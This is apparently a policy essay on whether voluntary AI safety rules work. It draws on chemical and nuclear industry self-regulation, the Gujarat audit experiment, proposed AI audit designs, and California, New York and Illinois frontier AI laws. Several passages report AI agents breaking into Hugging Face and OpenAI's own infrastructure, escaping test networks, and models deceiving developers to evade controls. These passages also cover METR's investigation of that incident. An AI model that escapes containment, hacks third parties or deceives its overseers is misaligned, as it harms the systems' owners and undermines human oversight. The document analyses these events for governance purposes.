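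Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They could compare members with non-members because American factories have to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

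The firms that joined were already dirtier than their peers, which by itself proves little because dirty firms have more to gain from a clean-up programme. But members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme started. King and Lenox concluded that firms could enjoy the reputation of membership without doing the work because nobody punished them for failing to do it.

Firms chose whether to join, which complicates this comparison. Members may have faced harder clean-up problems and would have done even worse on their own. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They identified influences, such as regulatory pressure on the firm as a whole, that made a firm more likely to join but should not have affected pollution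 at the particular plant being studied. They then used only the differences in membership that these influences explained. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of the average decline.

In contrast, the same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69%. Their paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), used a similar method on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2005.

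Both results assume that the factors that influenced whether companies joined the programme affected pollution and accidents only through joining, which nobody can fully verify. If the results are right, the difference makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, injures its workers and makes the news, while a little extra pollution spreads over neighbours who may never find out where it came from. The programme helped companies prevent accidents, which was already in their interest, but did not make them cut pollution, which was not.

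This suggests which voluntary AI rules are likely to work. A developer would lose a lot if someone stole its weights, so shared advice on preventing theft could be valuable even without enforcement. A promise to run an expensive biology trial before release and hold the model back if the results are bad is much more like the pollution code than the accident code, because it mainly protects people outside the company.

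### INPO and the nuclear operators

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them.

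INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who spend about two weeks watching people work, inspecting equipment and asking questions. INPO then gives the plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the ratings, but its president has shown each company's ratings to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant got a 4 had to face the people whose businesses he was endangering.

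A poor INPO rating embarrassed an operator and also cost it money every year, even without an accident. Federal rules require reactor owners to carry a large amount of property insurance, which most buy from a mutual insurer that the operators own together. That insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. An operator that left INPO would have struggled to keep its insurance, and without insurance it would have struggled to keep its licence.

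The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much that mattered. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the commission ordered the plant to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the board of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO could not fix the bad management on its own, but its opinion helped to decide who lost their jobs once the regulator had acted.

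The evidence that INPO improved safety is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, because every American operator joined and researchers had no non-members to compare them with. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but the commission was also tightening its rules after Three Mile Island. The system could also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid, even though both INPO and the commission had been inspecting the plant for years.

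### Which conditions AI meets

Two cases are too few to show for certain which difference mattered most. INPO had nearly everything that Responsible Care lacked, so it might have worked with less. But Peach Bottom suggests that inspection and peer pressure were not enough without the regulator. The chemical industry also had a regulator throughout, but that did not help the programme because the regulator took no interest in whether members followed the codes.

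| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect members | No, members reported on themselves | Yes, about every two years | Six companies due to hire auditors by 31 December |
| A bad result costs money | No | Yes, through insurance premiums | No direct link |
| A regulator backs the programme | No | Yes, it can close a plant | In the EU, for the code of practice; in the US, only by improvised means |
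| Members compete for the same customers | Often | Rarely in the 1980s | Intensely |
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Somewhat | Severely | Somewhat |

The table leaves out the number of companies, which is reasonably favorable for AI. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so inspectors could visit all of them, and none could escape notice as it might among 1,500. The companies also know one another's work well enough to judge it, as the nuclear operators did.

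The greatest difference between the nuclear and AI industries is competition. In the 1980s, an American electricity company usually had a local monopoly, so companies could copy each other's better methods of running reactors, or shut a reactor for repairs, without losing customers. An AI developer that sends engineers to inspect a rival would learn commercial secrets, and one that delays a model may lose sales that week. INPO's system of borrowing staff from other companies would therefore be hard to copy directly. A permanent inspectorate, like the one Thomas proposed for a self-regulatory organisation, would suit AI better.

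AI companies are also less dependent on one another's safety. Customers who lose confidence in one company's agents can buy another's, so a moderate accident at OpenAI might even help Anthropic. Politicians did question the whole industry after the Hugging Face attack, and the accord of September 2026 followed within months. But only a catastrophe would clearly hurt every company, and by then the incentive would come too late to prevent it.

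The law can create some of this dependence. If an accident at one American reactor causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute to a common pool. Suppose six AI developers had a similar arrangement, and one of Tern's models caused $12 billion of damage beyond its insurance. Each of the six would owe $2 billion. Northgate would have a strong reason to ask whether Tern was isolating its test networks properly, and to want an inspector with the power to find out. It would also have less reason to relax its own rules when Tern did, because Tern's carelessness would cost Northgate money too.

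A law would have to require companies to join such a pool, since the safest ones would be the least willing. The pool would also have to be large enough to matter while remaining affordable for the companies. Insurers would need a way to tell careful developers from careless ones. They could start by checking things that don't require an agreed test of a model's danger, such as whether a company had sealed its test environment and whether anyone was monitoring the alarms. INPO's inspectors began similarly, by looking at how people did their jobs.

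## What outside auditors can check before standards exist

An outside auditor can already check whether an AI company followed its own safety rules, and can partly check whether its controls work. Nobody can yet audit whether a frontier model is safe enough, because that would require a reliable test of its dangers and an agreed limit on risk. The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December to hire an auditor, and it is unclear which of these checks the auditor will make.

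A restaurant inspector has similar questions about a fridge. The log shows whether staff recorded the temperature every morning, as the restaurant's rules require. The inspector's own thermometer shows whether the fridge is at 5°C. But someone else must already have decided that 5°C is cold enough, based on research into how fast bacteria grow and a judgment about how much food poisoning to tolerate.

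### One framework, three audits

Suppose Northgate, the hypothetical developer, replaces its weak framework with a better one. Before each release, 100 novices will attempt laboratory tasks, 50 with the model's help and 50 without, and Northgate will hold the model back if the helped group does clearly better than the other. A filter must stop at least 999 of every 1,000 requests for help with a pathogen. If an agent leaves its test network, an alarm must reach a staff member within five minutes.

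In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether Northgate did what it promised. The auditor needs the plan for the trial, the raw results, the record of the release decision and the date of each, and should interview the people who ran the trial. An ordinary audit firm could do most of this today. The difficulty is usually the wording of the rule. If 12 of the 50 novices who had help succeed and only 7 of the others do, the gap could easily be luck, and the auditor can't say whether the helped group did "clearly better" until Northgate defines the phrase.

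In a controls audit, the auditor has to test whether the filter and the alarm work, using the same version of the filter that customers will face. Suppose the auditor sends 3,000 varied requests and the filter misses two. That is about 0.7 failures per 1,000, which is within Northgate's limit of one. But with so few failures, the true rate could be as high as 2.1 per 1,000 at 95% confidence, so the auditor can't confirm that the filter meets the rule. For the alarm, the auditor could stage escapes without warning, including one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. These tests are useful now, but they cover only the requests and escape routes that the auditor thought of.

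In a safety audit, the auditor judges whether Northgate should release the model at all. Even if the filter meets its limit, the auditor would need to know how many people will try to get past it, what they could do with the answers, and how much risk the public accepts. Two competent auditors could disagree about all of that but still agree that a model was too dangerous if nearly every novice who had its help finished the laboratory tasks and hardly any novice without it did.

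The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because its third-party audits, among other requirements, rely on methodologies that "do not yet exist". This is a good objection to safety audits but not to all audits, since an auditor can find out that Northgate cancelled its trial without a new methodology.

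### The competing designs

Google proposes starting with yearly compliance audits by established audit firms, with three protections for the audited companies. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as model cards. The company could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report. The final report would go confidentially to FARO, the industry-funded regulator that Google proposes.

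There are reasons for all of these arrangements. For example, a public report could expose an unfixed security hole to criminals. But an auditor is unlikely to learn of a cancelled trial from a model card, and would need the right to ask for documents that aren't on the list. The final report should also record each original finding next to the correction. Otherwise a company that fails the same check every year and fixes the problem just in time will look as good as one that never fails.

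The accord's auditor has to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted by Webindia123. The auditor could do this by staging an escape to see whether the detection system catches it, or just by reading that system's maintenance log. The company chooses the auditor and can presumably agree on the less demanding method. The signatories may also differ in how much they support audits. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI wants every state AI law to require independent audits, while Zuckerberg's main policy statement for Meta does not mention external audits.

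Anthropic's June 2026 framework comes closest to a safety audit. An evaluator would publish a review of how large the risks are and whether the company had redacted too much of its public report. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, but the company could not otherwise restrict what they published, including complaints about how it had treated them.

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. It would be meaningful for an evaluator to publish a disagreement about the risk, but one who expects to lose the client will be slower to do so. Evaluators would have less to fear if the government assigned them at random, but Anthropic only suggests this. Without a rule requiring it, each developer would choose its own evaluator.

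*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far an audit can be trusted, which is separate from what it covers. AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, led the work on the paper. At level 1, the best that auditors do today, they rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

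The levels measure how hard it would be to fool the auditor. A level 4 audit could establish that Northgate's filter misses only one request in 1,000, but people could still disagree about whether that rate is acceptable.

The paper also proposes that audit findings expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days or weeks. The result for Northgate's filter should lapse as soon as Northgate retrains it. An annual audit is often enough for things that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but the paper would add automatic monitoring for software and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

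| | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor mainly checks | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's plan | The company | Whether it followed its framework | FARO, in confidence |
| White House accord | The company | Whether controls operate "as intended" | The board committee |
| Anthropic's plan | The company, unless the government assigns one | Whether its risk assessment is sound | The public, apart from confidential details |
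| AVERI's plan | The company, under terms meant to prevent shopping | Whether its safety claims are true and its practices meet relevant standards | The public gets a summary; the board gets everything |

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator.

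Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire auditors, who measured emissions in three seasons and reported to the regulator. The system had sensible safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

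The researchers randomly put about half of the experiment's 473 plants under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

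Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new rules made such false reports 80% less likely. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad firms with good ones. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

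The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant can still bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody repeats the measurements, and repeat measurements help less if auditors still win clients through a reputation for leniency. AI rules that adopted only random assignment might therefore achieve much less than the experiment did.

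Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply in other sectors. The most important difference for AI is that Gujarat already had legal pollution limits and a standard way of measuring emissions. Two honest engineers who tested the same chimney in the same week would get similar readings, so a large gap between two readings was a sign of a bad audit.

The same reasoning works for compliance audits and for much of a controls audit. If one auditor reports that Northgate's filter missed two of 3,000 requests and another finds 60 misses in a similar set, the first auditor needs to explain the discrepancy. It doesn't work for safety audits, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is too dangerous, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage each to guess the other's conclusion.

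Another difference is that the Gujarat regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. It kept its harshest penalties for the plants furthest over the limit, which probably explains why those plants improved most. Under the accord, a damning report goes to the company's own directors. Central payment and random assignment might well make that report more honest, but the Gujarat results are no reason to think honest reports would change a company's behaviour if nobody could punish it.

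There are also far fewer AI auditors than the 30-plus audit firms that took part in Gujarat each year. If only three evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, a company has a one-in-three chance of drawing the most lenient one, so someone would need to repeat a good share of the evaluators' work.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

Last summer, two staff from the non-profit evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they expected to stay for two days but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

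The investigators had good access by industry standards. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The investigators could partly check for themselves whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the moment an agent wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Any auditor could use this method today. The check was worth doing because OpenAI had at first provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of a break-in, and the larger set it provided later substantially changed the investigators' understanding.

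The investigators could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and closed it to researchers after the attack. The investigators could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search those systems themselves. OpenAI also chose the dates they could examine, and those dates excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

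The agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behaviour, how far the break-in had reached, or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. An auditor under the accord would have to start with the safeguards, so a contract on METR's terms would not be enough.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires researchers to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR could interview staff and read most of the transcripts.

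Even the material METR did have was too much to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model whose copies had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had lied. An auditor with a year of Northgate's logs will have the same problem. Using models from several developers and having people reread a random sample would help, though both would add to the cost.

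OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond the omissions marked in the text. One of these omissions concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which readers would want to know.

METR acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. It said this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stood by its findings. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, because an evaluator that works by invitation still needs the next invitation. In Gujarat, the plants under the new rules had to admit whichever auditor the researchers sent. AI evaluators would need a similar legal right of access to be as free as those auditors to report unwelcome findings.

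### Who counts as an auditor

The accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator but doesn't define either word. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses cybersecurity and AI controls, objects in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not say who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, Northgate could hire the consultants who designed its alarm, ask them to examine only the alarm, and announce that it had passed an external audit.

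The article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would gain from a rule that kept out unaccredited competitors. Desai is still right about the text. Some of the remedies, such as making every auditor disclose its other business with the client and state what the audit left out, would also help Schellman's rivals. Desai concedes that firms like Schellman can't do the whole audit, because they know how to examine records and governance, while specialists in AI testing know how models behave and how people attack them. Northgate's auditor would need both kinds of expertise.

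Rules for auditors should not wait for technical standards, because forbidding an audit firm from owning shares in its client doesn't require knowing how to measure a model's danger. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published 11 days before the accord. They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, accept no payment that depends on the findings, and disclose what access they had. They also asked companies to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. METR's work at OpenAI met several of these conditions, but OpenAI could delete any non-public fact, which gave it some editorial control.

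The six companies could write most of these conditions into the contracts they are about to sign. It would take a few pages and would not delay the audits.

A fair reply to Desai is that early audits will help create the standards they lack. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that auditing, done well, would help people learn from real outcomes and update standards. METR's experience is a small example. Its investigators learned that a company's first search for relevant transcripts can miss most of them, and they found an easy way to test for gaps. A future standard could require that test. Similarly, if an auditor finds that nobody can apply Northgate's phrase "clearly better", the next rule writer will know to define it.

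Auditors can learn from one another only if they can see one another's work. METR published its methods and mistakes. Under Google's plan, FARO would at least receive all the reports and could compare them. Under the accord, each report would go to a different board, and no one would have to publish it. Early habits can also become standards for bad reasons. If the first auditors agree to read only model cards, companies will soon describe that as normal practice, and an auditor who asks for raw results will seem unreasonable.

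*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit body that would have the power to inspect auditors and revoke their accreditation. A board created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s oversees the auditors of American public companies in much the same way. Setting up such a body would take time. Meanwhile, each auditor could publish its methods, the access it received and any requests the company refused, without revealing security vulnerabilities. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large developers from 2028, and by then those auditors could learn from about a year of other auditors' mistakes.

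## Whether interim rules lead to binding law or delay it

Company safety rules have already become law in three American states. California, New York and Illinois all require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as the leading companies were already doing. But legislators in California and New York had first passed stricter bills. California's governor vetoed one, and New York's governor signed the other only after legislators agreed to weaken it. Interim rules can therefore lead to binding law that is weaker than it might have been.

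### How a pledge can forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models forestalling as a contest between an industry and the public. The companies first decide how much to do voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for a law. In the model, a campaign always succeeds but takes money and effort. Companies can prevent it by doing just enough voluntarily that campaigning is no longer worthwhile.

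Suppose a law would be worth 12 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 5. The public would gain 7 overall, so a pledge worth 7 is enough to prevent the campaign. If the companies keep the pledge, the public is as well off as it would have been after campaigning for the law, and the companies probably pay less. If they keep only half of it, the public gets 3.5, half of what it could have gained by campaigning.

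The public loses in this example because it expected the companies to keep the whole pledge. If it had expected them to keep half, they would have had to promise 14 to prevent the campaign, which is more than the law was worth. Half is a reasonable guess for AI, since the signatories of the 2023 White House commitments scored an average of 53% for keeping them, based on public evidence.

The example also assumes that the campaign is certain to succeed. With an even chance of success, campaigning is worth only 1 on average (half of 12, minus 5), so a pledge worth 1 is enough to prevent it. If companies had already made the larger pledge, the public would be better off with that pledge half kept than with a campaign that had less than about a 71% chance of success.

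If the public discovers the broken promises, it can still campaign for a law. Its payoff is 3.5, and a law would add 8.5, which is more than the 5 it would give up by campaigning. The loss therefore lasts only until people notice, as long as campaigning hasn't become harder. This is a good reason to combine pledges with compulsory disclosure.

A pledge could also lower the cost of the campaign, which the simple example leaves out. Paul Christiano expected company policies to have this effect. If a pledge worth 4 cuts the cost from 5 to 2, the public campaigns because the law adds 8, and it ends up with 10 (4 + 8 − 2). Without the pledge, it would have ended up with 7.

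Finally, the model treats the public as one group that pays for its own campaign. In practice, a few advocacy organisations pay most of the cost, while millions of people benefit. People who contribute nothing would get the full value of the law, so they lose when a pledge replaces it, even if the companies keep every promise.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the model with data on toxic chemical releases. They used growth in conservation group membership to measure the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less. Membership is an imperfect measure because conservation groups can also put pressure on companies in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a pledge is worth more when companies believe a law could follow.

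Companies may have other reasons to volunteer. Lyon mentions in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that pollution may be a sign of inefficient production, in which case cleaning up also saves money. Similarly, an AI company might improve the security of its test networks because a break-in would be embarrassing and expensive, regardless of what Congress was planning.

The absence of a law can also lead to a pledge. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes agreements between government and industry as potentially weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out a stronger one. This explanation fits the 2026 accord better than forestalling does, because the White House had already failed to agree on a FINRA-style regulator. If Lyon's account is right, removing the pledge would not produce a law.

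### What three states enacted

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, to be able to shut their models down, and to hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

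A year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out the largest models, so the objection can't be the whole explanation. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text closer to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

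| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 training operations; main duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same, plus over $100 million in computing costs | As in California | Legislators, with an exemption for small developers that companies also wanted |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Company practice since 2023 |
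| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Added by legislators |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year | Added by legislators, after California dropped it |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Added by legislators; New York first wanted $10 million and $30 million |
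| Starting date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | Illinois delayed part of its law in negotiations that included Anthropic |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) compares the thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains the split starting dates in Illinois. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* gives the Illinois deadlines and penalties.

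The duty to publish a framework is the clearest case of company practice becoming law. In the act reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators wrote that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice". Legislators made the practice compulsory because some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. It became a legal duty a little over two years after Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy.

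California's legislators also added duties that the companies' own policies had not generally included. A large developer must normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It must not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. It must also publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it. A developer would therefore have to explain a revision like the one Google DeepMind left unexplained, but it could still weaken a rule before publishing the explanation.

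The revenue threshold leaves a large gap. Northgate, the hypothetical developer with the fifty biology questions, earns only $400 million a year, so none of the three states would require it to publish a framework, however much it spends on research. If its smaller competitor, Tern, used enough computing power, California would require it to publish a basic report with each model and prohibit it from lying about catastrophic risks. But SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the state would have to use another law to punish Tern.

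Requirements for outside audits took longest to become law. SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026, and an early draft of SB 53 from 2030, but California enacted neither requirement. Illinois then became the first state to adopt one, in a bill that passed its Senate by 52 votes to 5. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small trade site, reports that negotiations over amendments included Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans. The amendments delayed part of the law to 2028 and made clear that it creates no civil liability.

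The Illinois auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft. This is stricter than the White House accord, which lets each company keep its audit private. But the Illinois audit covers only compliance, and the company still writes the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

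The three laws are good evidence that pledges do not stop legislators from acting. They are also consistent with pledges weakening the laws that pass, because a governor who wants a bill the industry can accept may well settle on what the industry already does. California and New York both kept mostly documentation duties and dropped those that would have let the state judge whether a model was safe enough.

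In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden's AI order made it compulsory to share safety test results with the government. But no statute backed the rule, so it ended when President Trump revoked the order.

### Enforcement so far

California had not announced a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the other two laws had not yet taken effect. The first serious test of SB 53 was the July attack on Hugging Face, which the state said did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

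The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains why. Most of it requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than that. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model can therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to tell the state.

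Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original, SB 1047. Its duty of reasonable care would have given the state a stronger legal basis for action, although its definition of critical harm was also very hard to meet. Nobody can know whether the bill would have prevented the attack.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company had once opposed the law and was the first major laboratory to ask for changes to it. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for behavior that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

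This amendment is useful, and a legislature should adopt it. But OpenAI proposed it after its own models had hacked a third party, when legislators were likely to act anyway. The company may want the law to work better and also prefer a narrow amendment to a broad one.

Meanwhile, the state investigated under its general powers. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, says that officials are also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws. When the state sued OpenAI in November, it relied on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53.

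California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If other laboratories have similar numbers, that is a further reason to require all of them to report.

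The older laws may also be more powerful. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, and far less for OpenAI. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person a company misled. With two defendants and a million people misled, the theoretical maximum would be $5 billion. No judge is likely to award that much, but the state could also get a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to surrender profits.

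California could use these laws because SB 53 left them in place. SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so a developer can't defend itself simply by pointing to a published framework. If SB 53 had replaced the older law, California might have had no law that covered the Hugging Face attack.

### Federal pre-emption and "reverse federalism"

California avoided overriding its own older laws, but under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides any state laws that conflict with it. Federal pre-emption can set a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even if it sets no rules of its own.

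The 2025 attempt to ban state AI regulation for ten years was of that last kind, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Later that year, Republicans tried to add pre-emption to an annual defence bill, and the Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the provision in the defence bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office.

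The best argument for pre-emption is that fifty different laws would be expensive to follow and would take engineers away from safety work. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that 741 AI bills were pending in the states. Those bills covered many subjects besides frontier safety, including discrimination by AI, so the total greatly overstates how many frontier safety laws developers might face. Only three states have passed comprehensive frontier safety laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard because they are so similar. A developer can publish one framework and satisfy all three with modest additions.

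Pre-emption also makes a stricter law harder to win. Suppose Congress passes a disclosure law worth 7 to the public, and a stricter law would be worth 12, a gain of 5. If a campaign for the stricter law would use resources worth 3 in one large state and 9 in Congress, it is worthwhile only in the state. A federal disclosure law that blocks state laws would therefore leave the public with the weaker law, probably for years.

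In 2025, OpenAI wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws and create a voluntary federal framework that set no rules. This would have forestalled binding law more completely than voluntary schemes usually do, because it would also have blocked state laws. Congress did not agree, and the company changed its approach.

In the new approach, "reverse federalism", several large states would pass matching laws that together create a national standard in practice while Congress is deadlocked. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, described this plan in a May 2026 interview with Politico, reposted by the advocacy group Encode. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June, would then write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law.

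Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, lists three elements he considers essential for every state: a framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns states against "policy creep" beyond these and wants them to leave national security and highly technical reviews to the federal government. He writes that democratic governments, "not solely" the laboratories, should make the critical decisions about frontier safety.

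This is a real change from 2025, and part of the division of labour is sensible, because California's emergency office is poorly suited to running classified tests of a model's hacking ability. But if states leave those tests to the federal government and it keeps them voluntary, no government can require them.

The list also shows why states should be free to depart from it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) points out that neither California nor New York requires an audit. Illinois does, and OpenAI now counts audits as essential. If Illinois had copied the first two states, the national baseline would have been lower. The next improvement will probably also begin as one state's "policy creep".

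Other companies take different positions on pre-emption. Anthropic called for a federal transparency law when SB 53 was about to take effect, to make the rules consistent across the country. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, it now opposes pre-emption unless the federal law meets or exceeds the standards it has proposed. They found no explicit position from Google. Anthropic's condition is good in principle, but its leaked draft bill suggests that it might accept a weaker law.

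### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

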